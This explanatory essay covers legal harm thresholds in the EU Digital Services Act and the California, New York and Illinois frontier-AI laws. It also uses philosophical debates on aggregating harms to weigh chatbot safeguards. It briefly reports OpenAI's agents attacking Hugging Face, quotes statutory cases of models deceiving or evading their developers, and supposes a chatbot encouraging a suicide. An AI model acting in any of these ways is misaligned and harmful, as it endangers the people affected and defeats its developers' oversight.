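On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission designated Reddit and Roblox too, and gave all three services until January 2027 to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They must assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that they also need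 an outside audit every year and can be fined up to 6% of their global revenue for violations. ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, Reddit at most 57.2 million and Roblox 46.6 million.

Legislators passed the Act shortly before ChatGPT came out, so lawyers have argued over how to apply it to a chatbot. Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. They thought that even without searching the web, it does much the same job as a search engine, because it answers questions using what it learned from a large part of the internet. It is hard to decide which users to count, because the Act counts people who submit a query and see information that the service has "indexed or presented", and ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some queries but not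 others.

The Commission agreed that ChatGPT is a hybrid and designated it as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million search users are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, and that it is still unclear how far the designation covers ordinary chat. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Someone in a suicidal crisis may talk to ChatGPT for hours without triggering a web search. If chat falls outside the Act, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of search results but not those of the conversations linked to deaths.

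Companies must update their user numbers at least every six months, and the European Commission revokes a designation after a full year below the threshold. If Roblox's EU user numbers fell by 4% and stayed there for a year, it would lose its designation even if each remaining user suffered twice as much harm as before.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, since the same companies operate in all three states.

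AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property"

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The amended law published by the New York State Senate (2026) has the same thresholds and single-incident rule. Neither law counts a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

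The limit of 50 people is based on how many people cross a line of serious harm, and it has the same oddities as a poverty line. Because the laws give a death no more weight than a serious injury, an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold, while one that kills 50 doesn't.

An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, with the same $1 billion threshold for property damage as the final law. If the two thresholds represented equal harm, the implied value of each death or serious injury would be about $10 million in the draft and about $20 million in the final law. Legislators probably did not intend these figures as an exchange rate, but they are the closest thing to a severity weight in these laws.

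Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which can involve smaller harms. A single death or injury is enough if it results from a developer losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

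Under these rules, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The investigations found no injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it in the way the last rule describes.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from using their models internally. The revenue threshold picks out developers that SB 53 calls "well-resourced", who can better afford the work. It doesn't measure total harm or the number of people affected.

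The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds for harm, training and revenue. The main difference, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is that large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year. The audits start in 2028 and check whether a developer has followed the rules, so they won't measure how much harm its models do.

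### Three invented events

Suppose a chatbot is large enough to meet every size threshold in these laws, and all of the duties have taken effect. Three things then happen:

- A user kills himself after the chatbot encourages him to.
- An update makes chats harder to leave, and 50 million users in the EU each lose an hour's sleep.
- A terrorist uses expert-level help from the chatbot to make a chemical weapon and kills 200 people.

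| Duty | One suicide | 50 million lose an hour's sleep | Attack kills 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: report to the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Act: report under Article 73 | Only if the chatbot is high-risk | No | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |
| Digital Services Act: assess and reduce such risks | Yes, if chat is covered | Yes, if chat is covered | Yes, if chat is covered |
| California: report within 15 days | Probably not | No | Yes |
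| New York and Illinois: report within 72 hours | Probably not | No | Yes |
| All three states: publish a plan for such risks | No | No | Yes |

The Digital Services Act has the same entry for all three events because its duties depend on the size of the service and apply before any event occurs. It is also the only law here that could require the company to address the lost sleep.

At 40 years of life per death, the attack takes 8,000 years of life and the suicide takes 40. The lost sleep totals about 5,700 years. Even if an hour of lost sleep is a hundredth as bad as an hour of lost life, the lost sleep is equivalent to 57 years of lost life, which is more than the suicide. But the AI Act requires a report only for the suicide. This is reasonable if reports are meant to get an investigator involved quickly, but a regulator who judged chatbots by these reports would never learn about the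 greater harm from lost sleep.

Small changes to the events would alter the table. If the terrorist had used the chatbot to plan an ordinary bombing, the 200 deaths would probably fall outside all three state laws, because conventional explosives aren't on the list and a human was in charge. The deaths would probably also fall outside the laws if the chatbot had only repeated information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

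The suicide is harder to classify. The EU duty depends on whether the chatbot at least indirectly led to the death, which is hard to establish when the user was already suicidal. The table has "probably not" for the states because encouraging suicide isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct. But the laws don't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that ignores its developer's rules on suicide is out of control.

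### Why regulators use counts, and what they miss

California's law requires a state department to review each year which models and developers the law should cover. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. User numbers, revenue and computing power meet these criteria fairly well.

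Total harm works badly as a legal threshold because nobody knows before a model's release how much harm it will do, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the harm afterward. If a law applied only to chatbots that caused more than 10,000 units of harm a year, companies could dispute the figure for years, and any duty to prevent harm would begin only after that much harm had been done.

A service's number of users is a reasonable proxy for total harm if services are about equally dangerous per user, since one with ten times as many users then does about ten times as much harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the new designations on similar grounds, saying the three services would face more scrutiny "in line with their large impact on our citizens and society".

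Size is a poor proxy for total harm when a small service is much more dangerous per user than a large one. A companion app with 2 million EU users does more total harm than a chatbot with 50 million if it does more than 25 times as much harm per user. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties could apply to the chatbot but not to the app. If the app ran on its own small model, the state laws wouldn't apply either. The AI Act would then require a report of a user's suicide only if the app was high-risk or the Commission had designated its model. California's legislators acknowledged a version of this problem when they wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

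A lower threshold would cover more small services, but it would also impose audits and paperwork on many harmless ones. Regulators could instead keep the threshold and make exceptions to include smaller services that look unusually dangerous. The AI Act does this to some extent by letting the Commission designate models that fall below the computing threshold. But a company then can't be sure in advance which rules will apply to it.

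The single-incident rule misses harm spread across many separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 300 separate suicides in a year, the total would be about six times the states' limit, but no single incident would come close to it. In the EU, the same deaths could lead to 300 reports.

Dropping the rule alone would not bring these deaths under the state laws, because the list of conduct would still exclude them. It would also create a problem for very large services. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the number of them who die in a year would probably be far above 50 even if the chatbot never did anything wrong. A yearly limit would therefore have to count only the deaths the chatbot caused. Estimating that number requires comparing its users with similar people who didn't use it, or who used a safer version.

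Researchers outside the companies have rarely had the data for such comparisons. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's designation gives approved researchers the right to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. So a threshold based only on the number of users could help researchers learn how badly those users are harmed, though only at services large enough to meet it.

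## Moral arguments about many small harms and one grave harm

Under the American state laws, no amount of lost sleep adds up to a catastrophe. Many people make a similar judgment about the transmitter room, an example from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on Jones, who works at a television station, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes while millions of people are watching. The match has an hour to go, and Jones's injuries won't get worse if he waits.

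If 100 million people are watching, waiting is better on headcount, because a rescue helps one person and slightly reduces the enjoyment of 100 million. Waiting is also better on total harm, unless an hour of shocks is more than 100 million times as bad as missing 15 minutes of football. Yet Scanlon thinks Jones's colleagues should free him at once, however large the audience. Many readers agree, and so reject the ranking that both measures give.

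In the invented chatbot example, the targeted safeguard prevents more total harm, so this problem doesn't arise. It would arise if the general safeguard spared all 10 million users 0.01 units of harm each, instead of only 1 million. The general safeguard would then prevent 100,000 units of harm, twice as much as the targeted safeguard, and would rank first on both measures. A company that chose it would leave 5,000 people to suffer serious harm so that 10 million could avoid a trivial one.

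### Do the numbers count at all?

Some philosophers deny that numbers matter even when the harms are equal. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977), John Taurek imagines that he has a drug and that six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone a 50% chance, and he would do the same if the drug could save either David or fifty others. On average, the coin flip saves three people instead of five in the first case, and 25.5 instead of 50 in the second.

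Taurek argues that if David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself. Taurek concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five, because other people may choose for David whatever he may choose for himself. Taurek also denies that losses to different people add up, since no one person would lose more than one life. Likewise, he writes, many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".

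This is a weak argument for targeted safeguards. Taurek also thinks we may save one stranger's arm instead of another's life, because the first stranger may choose to keep the arm. He allows only that the gap between two losses may be so wide that he would prevent the graver one.

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own, an excuse that a bystander with nothing to lose doesn't have. Parfit pointed out that if Taurek's reasoning were right, we would also have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony before another's minor pain. He could think of nobody else who accepted its assumptions.

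Parfit also defends adding up pain. Fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one, although the person never feels all fifty at once. If pains on different days can add up without anyone feeling the sum, so can pains in different people. He thinks saving the five does treat everyone equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Giving everyone's suffering the same weight supports ranking by the number of people affected only when each person suffers equal harm. When the harms are unequal, it means ranking by total harm.

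Taurek's view also has trouble with overlapping groups, as he admits in a footnote. Suppose a doctor can save Ann alone, Ann and Bob, or Carol alone. By Taurek's reasoning, the doctor should be indifferent between Carol and Ann, and between Carol and the pair. But saving the pair is clearly better than saving Ann alone. Cohen (2014) also argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that the view leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it.

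### Can enough headaches outweigh a death?

If harms to different people do add up, it is hard to explain why Jones should come first. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that anyone who judges actions only by their outcomes must accept that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. He reasons that enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation and death. The conclusion follows if every step is right and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

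In the simplest version of the argument, a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs. Ten billion mild headaches are therefore worse than one death, so a death has less than ten billion times the severity weight of a mild headache.

Anyone who adds up DALYs accepts a much lower weight. Tension-type headache has a disability weight of 0.037, so an hour of it counts as 0.037 hours of lost life. A death that takes away 40 years counts as about 351,000 hours, so about 9.5 million one-hour headaches count as much as the death.

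A critic can avoid Norcross's conclusion by rejecting one of the steps, perhaps by claiming that a death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. The critic can instead deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. But someone choosing between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches might then find that every option was worse than one of the others, so no choice was right.

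Dale Dorsey's *Headaches, Lives and Value* uses an account of human well-being to argue that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. Dorsey accepts that the chain of gradually lesser harms from death to headaches breaks at some point, where no number of the lesser harm outweighs one instance of the greater. It is difficult to say where, because if the steps are small, the harms on either side of the break are almost equally grave.

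Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, objects that Norcross's main argument rests on a false assumption. The philosopher John Broome has pointed out a gap in such arguments, since a chain of ever milder harms need not reach a headache. If a death has a severity of 100 and the next harms have severities of 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, the severity keeps falling but never drops below 50. The gap is less troubling when each step is a familiar injury, such as a broken leg or a sprained ankle.

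Norcross also argues that most of us already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet few people think the government must impose one. The usual explanation, that drivers accept the risk and benefit from the speed, doesn't cover the children, pedestrians and people killed by air pollution who are also among the victims. It also doesn't matter that nobody can name the victims. If an official's interference causes two prisoners to die instead of one, he has done something terrible even if there is no fact about which of them would have lived.

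Carlson calls the comparison with speed limits dubious. One reason to doubt it is that a speed limit spreads a small risk over everyone, whereas Norcross's original case involves killing one innocent person to stop the headaches. Someone could agree that the headaches are the worse outcome and still think the killing wrong. A company that picks the general safeguard doesn't kill anyone that directly, but its own product causes the harm it leaves in place, so it isn't just a bystander like Taurek with his drug.

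### Comparing one complaint with another

Parfit mentions a way to justify rescuing Jones without denying that pains add up. We could accept that the viewers' combined loss is the worse outcome and still think we ought to prevent Jones's agony, because the strength of a person's claim to help doesn't always depend on which outcome is worse.

In Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon requires people to base their objections on what a principle would mean for individuals, so nobody can object on behalf of a group. Jones can object to waiting because he would suffer an hour of agony, while each viewer can object to the rescue only because he or she would miss 15 minutes of a match. Jones's objection is stronger than any single viewer's,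 and the size of the audience doesn't matter.

This method has trouble when the harms are equal. David's objection to dying is as strong as that of each of the five, which seems to lead back to Taurek's coin. Scanlon answers that if a rescuer ignored the extra people, each of them could complain that his or her life had made no difference to the decision. David balances one of the five, and the other four break the tie. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examines this reasoning and a criticism of it by Michael Otsuka. Otsuka worries that an extra person breaks the tie only in combination with somebody else, so the argument still relies on a group.

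In the later *Justifiability to each person* (Parfit, 2003), Parfit objects that banning appeals to groups can save fewer lives and ignores how badly off people already are. Suppose one healthy person faces a harm of 10 units, and 1,000 seriously ill people face 9 units each. If we compare only the size of single harms, the healthy person comes first. Scanlon could give more weight to a complaint from someone who is already ill, but a thousand such people would still count for no more than one, except to break a tie.

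Parfit's own solution was to let people reject a principle because it leads to a worse outcome overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would remove much of what attracts people to contractualism, since many of them wanted an alternative to adding up harms.

### Limited aggregation

Comparing complaints one at a time also seems wrong when the smaller harm is still grave. It would lead us to save one person's life instead of a million people's legs. Supporters of limited aggregation want to add up grave harms, such as losing a leg, but not trivial ones, such as missing a football match.

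In Frances Kamm's example, we can save only one of two people, and saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat is too trivial to decide who lives. Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Under his rule, we first discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim it competes with, then add up the rest and help the group with the larger sum. He considers a claim too weak if its owner could not permissibly put it ahead of the stronger claim. A person may perhaps keep both legs at the cost of a stranger's life, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Taurek used the same kind of permission to argue instead that the number of people on each side never counts.

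A Dutch health care proposal used a simpler cut-off. It would have denied public money for any condition with an annual burden below 0.1 DALYs, such as toenail fungus, however many people had it.

Limited aggregation can produce circular rankings. In this hypothetical example, a harm counts only if it is at least a tenth as bad as the worst harm on the other side.

| Group | People | Harm to each | Total harm |
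|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| C | 100 | 3 | 300 |

The rule favors B over A, since 20 is more than a tenth of 100 and B has the larger total. It favors C over B, since 3 is more than a tenth of 20. But it favors A over C, because 3 is less than a tenth of 100, so C's harms don't count.

Voorhoeve answers by considering all the available options together. If all three groups need help, A's grave harm excludes C's mild harms from consideration, and the rule selects B. If nobody can help A, the rule selects C. Whether A can be helped therefore affects the choice between B and C, even though the rule selects A in neither case. Voorhoeve accepts this because he thinks the importance of a claim depends on which other claims it competes with.

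This means that a safety team could reverse the order of two safeguards by adding a third, against bioweapons, to its list, even if the company never pays for the third. The team could avoid this by ranking everything at once, but a company couldn't merge lists that two departments had drawn up separately. Van Gils goes further and argues that every version of limited aggregation works only with two groups of claimants. He urges contractualists to adopt a different method that handles any number of groups, though he concedes that it can't justify rescuing Jones.

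Repeated cases are another problem. Imagine a town of a million people. Each time a machine breaks down, its operator can spare either one person 10 units of harm or everyone 0.01 units. If 0.01 is too small to count against 10, the operator should always help the one person. Suppose this happens 2,000 times, with a different person in danger each time. Everyone then suffers 20 units of mild harm so that 2,000 people can each avoid 10. Even the people the operator helped would have been better off under the opposite policy.

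A supporter can reply that the operator should judge the whole policy, not each breakdown. Over 2,000 breakdowns, the mild harm adds up to 20 units per person, which is no longer too small to count. This seems right for chatbots, because a safeguard applies to every conversation, and a user who loses a minute in each of 1,000 chats loses more than 16 hours. But the reply doesn't settle how many decisions to combine. It also fails when different people suffer the mild harm each time, because then nobody's small losses add up.

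### Putting the worst off first

Parfit suggests that we may want to help Jones because he would be worse off than anyone else, rather than because his harm is so much larger than each viewer's. To separate these reasons, he asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the larger harm, but if we save the one person, the blind people will have both conditions. Someone who hesitates here cares about how people's lives go overall, as well as the size of the harm.

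Parfit uses the term "Maximin" for the principle that we should give priority to those who would be worst off. In its strict form, the number of better-off people never matters. In later work he developed a milder priority view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view still adds up benefits but gives more weight to those that go to worse-off people, much like poverty economists who square each person's shortfall from the poverty line.

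Suppose Jones suffers a harm of 10 units and each viewer suffers 0.01, with no other hardship in anyone's life. If we simply add up the harms, the total for 1,000 viewers equals Jones's harm. If we square each harm before adding, it takes a million viewers. The priority view therefore raises the number of viewers needed to match Jones's harm, but 100 million would still outweigh it.

Squaring each person's harm strongly favors the targeted safeguard. In the version of the invented example with starting levels, the targeted safeguard reduces each person's harm from 12 units to 2, which lowers the sum of squares by 140 per person, or 700,000 for 5,000 people. The general safeguard reduces each person's harm from 0.02 units to 0.01, which lowers the sum by only 3,000 even if it helps all 10 million users.

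But the result reverses if the 10 million users already have 30 units of hardship from other causes and the 5,000 have none. The general safeguard then lowers the sum of squares by about 6 million. Giving priority to the worst off therefore doesn't always favor the people who face the gravest harm from AI.

### A person's prior risk or the harm that results

In the example of Jones and the viewers, everyone knows what will happen to them. But safeguards usually reduce risks, and contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints about risk. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes two approaches. On the ex post approach, which Scanlon first defended, we look at the harms that people are likely to end up with. On the ex ante approach, we look at each person's prospects beforehand.

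Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) describes a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. There is time to produce only one vaccine.

| Vaccine | What happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with a permanent limp | 0 |
| 2 | 999,000 children recover fully, but 1,000 children whose names are known die | 1,000 |
| 3 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |

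Frick thinks it would be wrong to choose vaccine 2, under which 1,000 named children die, over vaccine 1, which leaves every child with a limp, because those 1,000 have a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. But he thinks we may choose vaccine 3 over vaccine 1, since a small risk of death may be better for every child than the certainty of a limp. On the ex post approach, vaccines 2 and 3 are almost equally objectionable, because about 1,000 children die either way.

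A critic can object that the ex ante approach gives too much weight to not knowing who will be harmed. Suppose a cheap blood test could show which 1,000 children vaccine 3 would fail to protect. Vaccine 3 is in every child's interest before the test, but afterwards 1,000 children have an overwhelming complaint. Although the number of deaths is the same, the planners have a reason not to run the test. A company that builds a detector for users in crisis is in a similar position, because the detector turns a tiny risk shared by all users into a large risk for people the company can identify.

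Frick recognizes that good prospects beforehand don't always justify a policy. A lottery that selected a few people for painful medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, but that wouldn't justify forcing the losers to take part. He therefore requires that each stage of a policy be justifiable to each person at the time. Under this requirement, a company couldn't ignore the users its detector had found just because they had once faced the same odds as everyone else.

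The ex ante approach can lead back to total harm. If nobody can tell which of the 10 million chatbot users will be among the 5,000 seriously harmed, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance. The targeted safeguard then spares each user an expected 0.005 units. The general safeguard spares each user an expected 0.001 units if it helps a million users, and 0.01 if it helps all of them. Every user would prefer the targeted safeguard in the first case and the general one in the second. A planner who adds up expected harm would make the same choices, because everyone has the same chance of each harm. If some users know that they are at high risk, their complaints are much stronger than other people's.

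It also helps to resolve the prevention paradox. A small benefit to each person in a population can be a good reason for a general measure if nobody has a much larger benefit at stake. When somebody does, the conflict John describes between helping those at greatest risk and doing the most good returns.

Norcross used risk to argue for his view of headaches. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), he asks us to compare three events:

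- One person dies.
- Five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death.
- Five million people have a moderate headache for a day.

Most people would prefer one death to a small risk shared by five million people that will kill five of them on average. But most would also accept that risk to avoid five million headaches, since they would drive to a shop for painkillers despite the small chance of a fatal crash. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches, but many of the same people deny this.

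Beckers and colleagues reply that these judgments are about different risks. Norcross illustrates the shared risk with a poisonous gas when he compares it with a death, but with driving when he compares it with headaches. Their adjustment to probabilities raises frightening risks and lowers familiar ones, which makes the preferences consistent.

This explains how people can hold all three opinions, but it doesn't show that they should. The adjustment can also distort the comparison between the vaccines. If each death counts as one unit of harm, Vaccine 2 does 1,000 units, because the deaths are certain. Vaccine 3 does 1,000 units if the team uses the true probability of 0.1%, none if it rounds that to zero, and 10,000 if it treats the risk as 1%.

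Beckers and colleagues also suggest that their penalty for concentrating harm on one group could explain why a single death seems worse than any number of headaches, since the group could be one person. By that reasoning, Jones's colleagues should free him if the penalty for leaving him is larger than the viewers' combined loss. But if the audience is big enough, its combined loss will exceed any fixed penalty. Beckers and colleagues also add the penalty only once, so it is the same for one victim as for 5,000.

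### Extinction and people who don't exist yet

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

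In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only people alive now count, the second war is about 1% worse on both headcount and total harm. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that future people could add 10¹⁶ lives to the count, if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years and each lives for about a century. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

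Suppose one safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million and another is certain to save 10,000 living people. If only living people count, the extinction safeguard saves 8,000 people on average, so it ranks below the other on both total harm and number of people affected. If the future people in Bostrom's estimate also count, it saves about 10 billion on average and ranks higher on both. The two measures agree because the harm per person is the same throughout, and the ranking depends on whether people who might never exist count.

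One objection is that extinction doesn't harm people who are never born, because they don't exist to miss anything, but this reasoning is hard to apply consistently. Parfit observed that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a reckless policy ruins life in the 23rd century, the people living then can't claim it made them worse off, because without it other people would have existed instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Under the definition of an affected person as anyone harmed, both total harm and the number of people affected would exclude these people if harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been.

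Another objection is that adding up possible lives leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. This conclusion has the same structure as Norcross's argument, with barely good lives in place of headaches. People who think no number of headaches can outweigh a death may reject the repugnant conclusion for the same reason.

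The figure of 10¹⁶ also assumes that humanity survives all the other dangers of the next billion years. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% a century, the average remaining future would be about 100 centuries, or 100 billion lives, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. The safeguard against extinction would still save about 100,000 lives on average, ten times as many as the other safeguard. But that result depends on the one-in-a-million estimate, which nobody can check, so it is open to the same objection as the estimates for biological attacks.

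The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists future people among those contractualism seems to leave out, and Scanlon doesn't let anyone reject a principle just because an outcome is bad in itself. Politika, a French online encyclopedia, explains that his theory covers only the legitimate demands people make on each other on their own behalf. A contractualist could still think that extinction would be a tragedy for other reasons, but would need something outside the theory to weigh it against the pain of someone like Jones.

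### The two safeguards under each position

The table applies each position to both versions of the invented example. In both, the targeted safeguard spares 5,000 users 10 units of harm each. The general safeguard spares users 0.01 units each, with 1 million users in one version and 10 million in the other. The limited aggregation row assumes that a harm a thousandth as bad as the gravest one is too small to count. The priority row squares each person's harm and assumes that users face no other hardship. The ex ante row assumes that all users face the same risks.

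| Position | General safeguard helps 1 million | General safeguard helps 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | General | General |
| Total harm, including Norcross's view | Targeted | General |
| Taurek | No clear duty, but probably targeted | No clear duty, but probably targeted |
| Scanlon, judging by the harms that result | Targeted | Targeted |
| Limited aggregation | Targeted | Targeted |
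| Maximin | Targeted | Targeted |
| Priority view | Targeted | Targeted |
| Contractualism, judging by prior risk | Targeted | General |

Headcount is the only position that favors the general safeguard when it helps a million users. When the safeguard helps all 10 million, the choice depends partly on whether the company can already identify the 5,000 users. If it can, each of them has 10 units at stake while everyone else has 0.01, and the last row changes to "Targeted".
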